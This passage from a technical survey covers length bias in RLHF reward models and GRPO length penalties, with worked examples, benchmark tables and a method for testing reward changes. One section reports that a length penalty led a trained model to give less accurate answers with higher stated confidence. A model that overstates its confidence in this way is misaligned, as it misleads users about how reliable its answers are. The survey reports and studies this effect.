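Zhao and colleagues compared four reward models built on Qwen2.5-7B. The last two columns describe models that they trained with DPO on each reward model's choices:

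| Reward model | Accuracy when people preferred the longer answer | Accuracy when they preferred the shorter answer | Length-controlled win rate | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.7% | 56.9% | 58.6% | 254 |
| Linear penalty | 79.8% | 59.0% | 57.7% | 227 |
| ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 58.9% | 244 |
| Fitted curve | 73.6% | 65.7% | 62.2% | 174 |

Overall accuracy was about 70 percent for all four, so this common measure would not have shown the differences. The fitted curve also gave the highest win rate with Gemma2-9B, though by a smaller margin. A curve is more flexible than a straight line, but the method still assumes that quality is unrelated to length. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this may be false, since people often value thorough explanations and sometimes ask for long answers.

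### Pairs that change only length or only content

Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, try to separate the effects of length and content by editing responses. When a reward model prefers a long answer A to a short answer B, they generate several versions of A that keep its meaning but match B's length. If the reward model usually prefers B to these versions, they conclude that length caused the original preference and train the model to prefer B to the shortened A. They also create versions of a response with the same length but worse content, and train the model to prefer the original.

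This approach assumes less about legitimate length. It counts facts and explanations as content, so an answer that is longer because it is more informative can keep its advantage. But the method requires that an editor can change length without changing meaning. If A can't fit into B's length without losing a useful explanation, the reversal reflects lost content, and training on it would teach the model to undervalue detail. Also, the biased reward model, rather than a person, assigns the new label by comparing the answers at equal length. Kim, Oh and Lee report less length bias and more concise outputs from the trained policy.

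*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) uses edited pairs more crudely. The researchers add an unwanted feature, such as length, jargon or vagueness, to the answer people had already rejected, then train the reward model to prefer the answer people chose. This reduced the bias for all five features tested. But extra length never helps in the edited pairs, so the researchers also include ordinary human comparisons.

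### Prompts that call for different lengths

A tutorial should be longer than a definition, so a single length correction can't suit requests for both. *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo et al., 2025) keeps both of ODIN's heads and adds a third that sets the weight of the length score based on the prompt. On WebGPT, the resulting reward model was 63.2 percent accurate, compared with 62.2 percent for an ordinary one, 57.9 percent for ODIN and 59.1 percent for balanced data. GPT-4o then judged answers from policies trained with PPO on these reward models. It chose the new model's policy over the ordinary model's 37 percent of the time and the ordinary model's 28 percent of the time. ODIN's policy narrowly lost to the ordinary model's.

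These results suggest that removing all length preference goes too far, but they don't show that the restored preference is legitimate. The researchers divided the test data into length-sensitive and length-neutral pairs according to which answer was longer, so any preference for length, justified or not, raises accuracy on the first group. For prompts that specify a length, *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling* proposes learning the length requirement separately from the preference for content.

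### Long correct answers in a group average

Engineers also add length terms to rewards from programs that check mathematics answers, to favor concise solutions. This deliberately changes the objective, and in GRPO it can have an unwanted effect on correct answers.

*DRPO* (2025) gives an example with three correct and three wrong responses. A length penalty lowers the correct responses' rewards from 1 to 0.73, 0.6 and 0.2, while the wrong ones stay at 0. The longest correct response, at 0.2, is now below the group average of 0.255. Its normalized advantage falls from 1 to −0.17, so training makes it less likely.

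*Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) traces the problem to the wrong answers in the average. Suppose correct responses earn 1 − λ|y| and make up a fraction p of the group, with an average length of L. Before division by the standard deviation, the advantage of a correct response is

(1 − p) − λ(|y| − pL)

The penalty compares a response's length with pL instead of L. If half the responses are correct (p = 0.5) and those average 1,000 tokens (L = 1,000), the comparison length is 500. The paper calls this penalty exaggerated, but using pL instead of L lowers the advantage of every correct response in the group by the same amount. A correct response of average length has an advantage of (1 − p)(1 − λL), which is positive whenever its reward, 1 − λL, is positive. If all correct responses earn positive rewards, only those longer than the average correct response can have a negative advantage.

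The gradient is still accurate when a correct response gets a negative advantage, because that response is below average under the penalized reward. It still has a higher advantage than the wrong responses. But training now discourages a correct solution, when the engineer wanted only a mild preference for brevity. In a network that shares its parameters across problems, this could also weaken reasoning that harder problems need.

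Penalizing the length of wrong answers causes a different problem. When every response in a group is wrong, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the penalty weight λ, just as it cancels β when the KL penalty is part of the normalized reward. Two wrong answers of 1,000 and 1,001 tokens therefore get advantages of +1 and −1. The advantages keep these values as the lengths converge, so the advantage per token of difference grows without limit. For this reason, *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) is right to recommend applying the length penalty only to correct answers, although it mistakenly concludes from a two-response example that the advantages themselves grow without limit.

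### SmartThinker's bound on the penalty

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SmartThinker*, derive the largest penalty that never gives a correct response a negative advantage. Let d be the number of tokens by which a correct response exceeds a target length, with d = 0 for shorter responses and for all wrong ones. Correct responses earn 1 − λd and wrong ones earn 0. If a fraction p_err of the group is wrong and d averages d̄ over the whole group, the average reward is

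1 − p_err − λd̄

The correct response with the largest excess, d_max, has the lowest reward of any correct response. It stays at or above the average if

1 − λd_max ≥ 1 − p_err − λd̄

Rearranging gives the bound:

λ ≤ p_err / (d_max − d̄)

All correct responses are then at or above the average, so the wrong ones, which all get the same reward, must be at or below it.

The target is an estimate of the length at which answers are most likely to be correct. Hu and colleagues assume that the lengths of all responses follow a normal distribution with mean μ₁ and variance σ₁², and that the lengths of correct ones follow another with mean μ₂ and variance σ₂². If σ₁² is larger than σ₂², Bayes' rule puts the best length at

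(σ₁²μ₂ − σ₂²μ₁) / (σ₁² − σ₂²)

For example, if all responses average 5,000 tokens with a standard deviation of 2,000, and correct ones average 4,500 with a standard deviation of 1,500, the target is about 3,860. The method always keeps the target within the range of lengths in the group. With only eight responses per group, these estimates will be noisy.

In the earlier group of A, B, C and C, the correct lengths of 10 and 40 vary more than the lengths of the whole group, so the method uses the shortest length, 10, as the target. B exceeds it by 30 tokens, so d̄ = 7.5 and λ can be at most 0.5/22.5, or about 0.022. At that value, B's reward is 1/3, which equals the group average, so its advantage is zero.

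SmartThinker always uses the largest allowed λ. The correct response furthest above the target therefore gets an advantage of zero, whether it exceeds the target by one token or 30. When every response is correct, p_err is zero, so the method does not penalize length on problems the model always solves, where long reasoning may be most wasteful. The coefficient also changes with every sampled group, so training does not maximize any fixed reward.

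Hu and colleagues trained three reasoning models and averaged their results over three mathematics benchmarks:

| Model | Tokens before | Tokens after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 9,980 | 5,169 | 60.7% | 61.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 8,463 | 5,382 | 73.1% | 74.5% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 | 13,040 | 7,747 | 88.5% | 89.0% |

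The reductions in length are large, but the gains in accuracy are small enough that some could be chance. Each model attempted the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME four times, for 120 attempts in total. The 1.5-billion-parameter model improved from 24.2 to 25.0 percent, which is one more correct answer. The 7-billion-parameter model improved from 35.0 to 40.8 percent, which is seven more.

A fixed coefficient reduced the smallest model's average response to 3,644 tokens and its accuracy to 57.5 percent. This fits the argument for the bound, but the fixed coefficient shortened responses much more than the bounded one did, so the comparison doesn't show whether the bound preserved accuracy by avoiding negative advantages or simply by putting less pressure on length. Training also stopped every response at 8,000 tokens, far below the 15,199 that the smallest model had averaged on the AIME problems.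 That limit discourages long responses by itself and probably accounts for some of the shortening.

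## Testing a transformed reward before and after training

An engineer can test a reward change by comparing first the target policies, then the expected gradients, and finally trained models. These three stages match the three senses of preserved behavior. The first two stages need no training and reveal many of the problems that would otherwise appear only after an expensive run.

### Compare the target policies

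Start with a few prompts and a small set of responses to each. The responses should vary in correctness and length, and should include one that the token limit cuts off. Score every response with the actual reward code, before and after the change, and calculate

d(y) = r′(x,y)/β′ − r(x,y)/β

If d is the same for every response to a prompt, the two target policies agree on those responses. Otherwise, let w be the difference between the largest and smallest values of d. The change multiplies or divides the odds between any two responses by at most e^w. In the three-response example with β = 0.5, adding 3 to every reward gives d = 6 for each response, so w = 0. Doubling the rewards gives d values of 2, 2 and 0, so w = 2 and some odds change by a factor of e^2 ≈ 7.4.

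This comparison is exact for the responses it includes, because the target policy's odds between two responses don't depend on any other response. It can still miss a change that affects only responses outside the set. If the reward code uses batch statistics, the engineer should also score the same response in several batches.

If the test fails, the new reward has a different optimum, and changing the optimizer will not fix that. The cause is often clear from how d varies. If d rises in proportion to the original reward, the change is a rescaling, and adjusting β will undo it. If d rises in proportion to length, the change includes a per-token offset.

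One can estimate the practical effect by sampling responses from the reference policy and weighting each by exp(r/β). Lamparth and colleagues point out that if one of N samples is drawn in proportion to these weights, its distribution approaches the target policy as N grows. The weighted averages therefore estimate the target's length and accuracy, but only if the weight is spread over many samples. If one of 64 responses has 90 percent of the total weight, the estimate is about as reliable as one from 1.2 independent samples.

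### Why a reward distance of zero is not enough

Researchers have also developed general measures of the distance between two rewards. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). It first replaces each reward R with a standard form that is the same for all rewards that differ only by potential-based shaping:

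C(R)(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + E[γR(s′,A,S′) − R(s,A,S′) − γR(S,A,S′)]

The expectation is over states S and S′ and actions A, drawn independently from distributions that the user chooses. If shaping adds a potential to s or s′, the terms in the expectation cancel it. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two standard forms and defines the distance as √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards and 1 for perfectly anticorrelated ones.

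*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) defines a family of distances between reward functions called Standardised Reward Comparison. One version subtracts the expected future reward under a fixed policy from each reward, divides each result by its size, and measures the distance between the two. A STARC distance is zero exactly when both rewards rank all policies in the same order by expected reward. The paper proves that the distance gives an upper and a lower bound on worst-case regret, neither of which EPIC gives in this form. Regret here is the reward lost by optimizing the wrong function, relative to the reward's range.

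Ranking policies by expected reward leaves out the KL penalty. Both measures ignore positive scaling, which is harmless without a penalty. But scaling is not among the changes that Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues found to preserve a policy trained with an entropy bonus of fixed strength. The three-response example shows how much this can matter, using the reference policy as STARC's fixed policy and β = 0.5:

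| Rewards for A, B, C | After subtracting the average | After dividing by size | Target probability of the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 | 0.577, 0.577, −0.577 | 0.119 |
| 2, 2, 0 | 1, 1, −1 | 0.577, 0.577, −0.577 | 0.018 |
| 10, 10, 0 | 5, 5, −5 | 0.577, 0.577, −0.577 | 0.000000002 |
| 1, 1, 0.99 | 0.005, 0.005, −0.005 | 0.577, 0.577, −0.577 | 0.495 |

The distance between any two of the four rewards is zero under both EPIC and STARC, but the probability of the wrong answer ranges from about two in a billion to almost one half.

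An estimated distance above zero is not conclusive either. In a simulated robot-arm task, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues estimated a STARC distance of 0.90 between two rewards that differed only by shaping, although the true distance was zero. The estimate for a reward and its negative was 1.71. They attribute the error to sampling noise, which can only increase the estimate. EPIC is also difficult to apply to text because its formula requires rewards for jumps between unrelated partial responses. According to *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022), such inputs lie outside a learned reward's training data, where its values are inaccurate.

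These distances are better suited to comparing a learned reward with a known one without training a policy, as the survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation with regret was 0.86 for a STARC distance and 0.78 for EPIC. w is the better measure for a reward change under a KL penalty because it keeps the reward's scale.

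### Compare expected gradients by enumeration

The next stage checks the training code on a model so small that a program can list every response. With two ordinary tokens, an end token and a limit of four tokens, 15 possible responses end and the limit cuts off another 16, for a total of 31. This gives 961 ordered groups of two responses. Running the real loss code on every group and weighting each result by the group's probability gives the expected update with no sampling noise. The engineer can compare this with the exact gradient of J.

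The comparison should cover several policies. At the reference policy, the KL penalty has no gradient, so an error in the penalty would not show up. At the target policy, the exact gradient of J is zero, so any nonzero expected update is an error. The engineer should also repeat the enumeration with groups from an older policy to test clipping and importance weights.

The update need not equal the exact gradient. *Policy Improvement Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, for rewards of 1 and 0 and ignoring clipping, GRPO's division by the standard deviation rescales the gradient by a factor that depends on the prompt's success rate. *SocialRL* (2026) proves that finite groups also add an error, which shrinks in proportion to 1/G, where G is the group size. The engineer should therefore check the direction of the reward term on each prompt, then the ratio of its size to that of the exact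 gradient. If that ratio is the same on every prompt and for the KL term, it only changes the learning rate. If it varies between prompts, it changes the prompts' relative weights, and if the KL term doesn't share it, it also changes the effective β.

It's safer to compare gradients component by component than to rely on a single similarity score, which can miss a serious difference. In the three-response example with a baseline of 0.5, the gradients with and without division by length have a cosine similarity of 0.93. Yet dividing by length changes A's score from rising more slowly than B's to rising almost three times as fast.

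If the targets match but the expected gradients differ in direction, the cause is some part of the loss, such as length division, the KL estimator, clipping or advantage normalization.

### Train paired models

The last stage is to train models with the old and new rewards, using the same starting checkpoint, prompts, data order and random seeds. Nohara and colleagues used a similar design to compare length-control methods. They turned off DAPO's built-in length penalty, trained every model in a given setting for the same number of steps, and updated each model using only responses from its current version.

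Separating the effect of the change from chance requires several seeds. If final accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, four runs of each version give a 95 percent confidence interval of about ±1.7 points for the difference. A pair of runs with a known change, such as half the usual β, shows whether the experiment can detect an effect.

The main comparison should use the original reward and β for both models, whatever reward each was trained on. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) recommends J, the reward minus the KL penalty, as a single measure of training methods. A policy's J is lower than the target's by β times the policy's divergence from the target. In the three-response example, the target scores 0.717, so a model that scores 0.70 has a divergence of 0.034 and one that scores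 0.65 has a divergence of 0.134. For a real model the target's score is unknown, but it cancels when we subtract one model's J from another's.

If the first two stages pass but the trained models still differ by more than runs with different seeds do, the likely causes are gradient noise, old data, the critic or the optimizer. If the first stage fails but the trained models look alike, the change may still be harmful, because a short run may end long before the difference between the two targets shows up in the models.

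### What to log

Average reward and average length can conceal most of the effects in these tests. The following measurements separate them:

| Measurement | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Length of correct and of wrong responses, separately | If only the wrong ones grow, the loss may be dividing by response length |
| Probability of the end token, after the final answer and at fixed positions | A change in when the model stops, often before average length moves |
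| Share of responses that reach the token limit | Whether the limit is controlling length, and how often the cutoff rule sets the reward |
| KL divergence per response and per token | Whether the model is drifting at each token or only writing more tokens |
| Effective β, for prompts grouped by initial success rate | Whether normalization weakens the penalty on easy or hard prompts |

The split by correctness matters because accuracy also affects average length. Suppose correct responses average 1,000 tokens, wrong ones average 3,000, and half are correct, so the overall average is 2,000. If both kinds get 10 percent longer while accuracy rises to 80 percent, the overall average falls to 1,540.

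For rewards of 1 and 0, the engineer can estimate the effective β from a trained model. At the target policy, the log-odds of a correct answer have risen by 1/β, so the effective β is 1 divided by the rise. In the earlier calculation with groups of eight and a nominal β of 0.5, GRPO's scaling raised success from 2 to 46 percent on a hard prompt, which gives an estimate of 0.27, and from 50 to 99.5 percent on an easier one, which gives 0.19. This method works only once training has nearly settled, because an unfinished run looks like one with a stronger penalty.

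Training libraries record some of these quantities. Swift, an open-source library, logs the share of responses cut off by the length limit and the share of samples in groups where every response earned the same reward. It also logs the standard deviation of the reward both across all responses and within each group; the within-group figure is the one relevant to GRPO's scaling. Swift records the KL divergence only when β is above zero, so in a run without a penalty it has to be measured separately.

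For reasoning models, Nohara and colleagues suggest two further measures. Mode accuracy is the share of problems on which the model's most common answer is correct, and mode leakage is the average share of samples that give a different answer from the most common one. In their experiments, mode accuracy kept rising with response length even where ordinary accuracy leveled off or fell, because the answers became more scattered. A drop in accuracy after a reward change may therefore come from more scattered answers rather than from worse most common answers.

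### A length penalty that made a model less accurate

Lamparth and colleagues show why the paired runs should also measure behavior the change was not meant to affect. They used GRPO to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts, with an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model and β = 0.02. They subtracted λ points per 100 tokens from each reward, with λ set to 0, 4 or 8. They ran each setting with four seeds for 600 steps, with four responses per prompt and a limit of 256 tokens.

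| Measurement | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on MMLU (multiple choice) | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (free answers) | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

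The penalty shortened responses as intended and did not change multiple-choice accuracy, but the model's free-form answers became less accurate while its stated confidence rose. Training without the penalty caused neither the drop in accuracy nor the rise in confidence. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, meaning that correcting one bias pushes the model toward another. They suggest that the penalty discouraged hedging, which takes extra words, and that reward models tend to score confident answers highly.

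There is good evidence that the penalty caused the harm, although the 95 percent interval for TriviaQA accuracy at λ = 8 is wide, from 29 to 52 percent. The evidence for the mechanism is weaker. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew by 19 points, but 15 of those points came from lower accuracy and only 4 from higher confidence. The researchers did not test whether this reward model favors stated confidence, or whether the penalized model declined to answer more often.

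The penalty was also very strong. At λ = 8 it subtracted 0.08 points per token, so with β = 0.02 and no standardization, every extra token would multiply a response's odds under the target policy by e⁻⁴, or about 0.02. Even if GRPO divided the rewards by a standard deviation of 5, the factor would be e⁻⁰·⁸, or about 0.45. Such a target would favor answers far shorter than 170 tokens, so the results describe an early point in training rather than the optimum.

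Lamparth and colleagues also prove that scores on a fixed set of test responses cannot be used to detect this kind of shift. In their construction, responses have three features, say length, confidence and quality. The reward model adds all three, the true reward is quality alone, and the correction removes length. If the features follow a normal distribution under the reference policy, removing the length term changes the target's average quality by −ρ/β, where ρ is the correlation between length and quality. At β = 0.5, quality falls by one standard deviation if ρ is 0.5 and rises by one if ρ is −0.5. Confidence changes by the same rule, with its own correlation with length in place of ρ. Ranking accuracy, win rates on the fixed responses, and EPIC and STARC distances are identical whatever these correlations are, because neither the rewards nor the test responses have changed.

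Ranking accuracy and win rates on fixed responses also don't detect changes in reward scale, since halving every reward leaves the rankings the same. Win rates between trained models reflect a loss of quality, but they can't show whether the model has replaced one bias with another.

Such benchmarks can still be useful despite the proof. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment with ten reward models in which benchmark accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with results after best-of-n selection and 0.61 after PPO. The theorem also applies only when the test responses do not come from the reference policy. When they do, and β is known, reweighting them by exp(r/β) estimates the shift, as in the first stage above.

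Lamparth and colleagues propose testing the corrected reward in best-of-n selection or a short training run. The test measures changes in true quality, using a judge independent of the reward, and in untargeted features, including at least confidence and sycophancy. Researchers should also report the reward's standard deviation before and after the correction, and repeat the test with at least two reference policies from different model families. If quality falls, they should try weaker versions of the correction. If one of these improves quality, the original was too strong. If none does, the correction probably removed useful information. None of the 30 published methods that Lamparth and colleagues reviewed reported enough to rule out substitution. Even a full evaluation can miss changes in features it doesn't measure.

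### An audit of one pipeline

Suppose an engineer assigns rewards of 1 and 0 and standardizes them into advantages with GRPO, as in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*. To discourage long answers, the engineer subtracts 0.01 per token from each response's advantage. The program then divides each response's loss by its length and separately adds an exact KL penalty with β = 0.5.

In the three-response example with large groups, standardizing at the reference policy turns the rewards into +1, +1 and −1. With that scale held fixed, the first test shows two changes. Standardizing doubles the reward gap between right and wrong answers, which lowers the target probability of a wrong answer from 0.119 to 0.018. The token cost then raises that probability to 0.020 and shortens the target's average response from 27.9 tokens to 23.5. If the engineer had subtracted the cost before standardizing, the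 division would have enlarged the cost too, and the average response would have been 18.9 tokens.

On this evidence the cost should work. The gradient test shows that it doesn't. These are the expected gradients at the reference policy, with the length-divided rows multiplied by 24 as before:

| Program | A (correct, 10 tokens) | B (correct, 40 tokens) | C (wrong, 20 tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant divisor, no token cost | +0.200 | +0.300 | −0.500 |
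| Constant divisor, token cost | +0.228 | +0.252 | −0.480 |
| Divided by length, no token cost | +0.468 | +0.162 | −0.630 |
| Divided by length, token cost | +0.468 | +0.162 | −0.630 |

The last two rows are identical. Dividing a response's total length penalty of 0.01|y| by |y| leaves 0.01 for every response. The penalty therefore acts like a constant baseline and adds only noise, at least until clipping or old data affect the updates. Paired runs with and without the penalty would produce responses of about the same length, and raising the penalty would only add more noise.

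If the program subtracts the group mean again after applying the cost, the cost does have an indirect effect. The subtraction adds back the average cost of 0.24, and dividing that amount by length favors short responses. The gradients become +0.523, +0.115 and −0.637.

Standardization also makes the per-token penalty depend on the prompt's difficulty. In units of the original reward, the penalty is 0.01 times the group's standard deviation, which is 0.005 on a prompt with a 50 percent success rate and 0.0014 on one with a 2 percent success rate.

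The engineer can repair the program by subtracting the length penalty from the raw reward, using a leave-one-out baseline, omitting the standard deviation and dividing the loss by a constant. The expected gradient then matches that of the earlier example with a per-token offset of −0.01, whose target averages 23.1 tokens. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that removing both original divisions makes the gradient noisier, so the repaired program may need larger groups. Because the penalty now works as coded, the engineer also has to decide whether shorter answers are worth the rise in wrong ones from 0.119 to 0.132.
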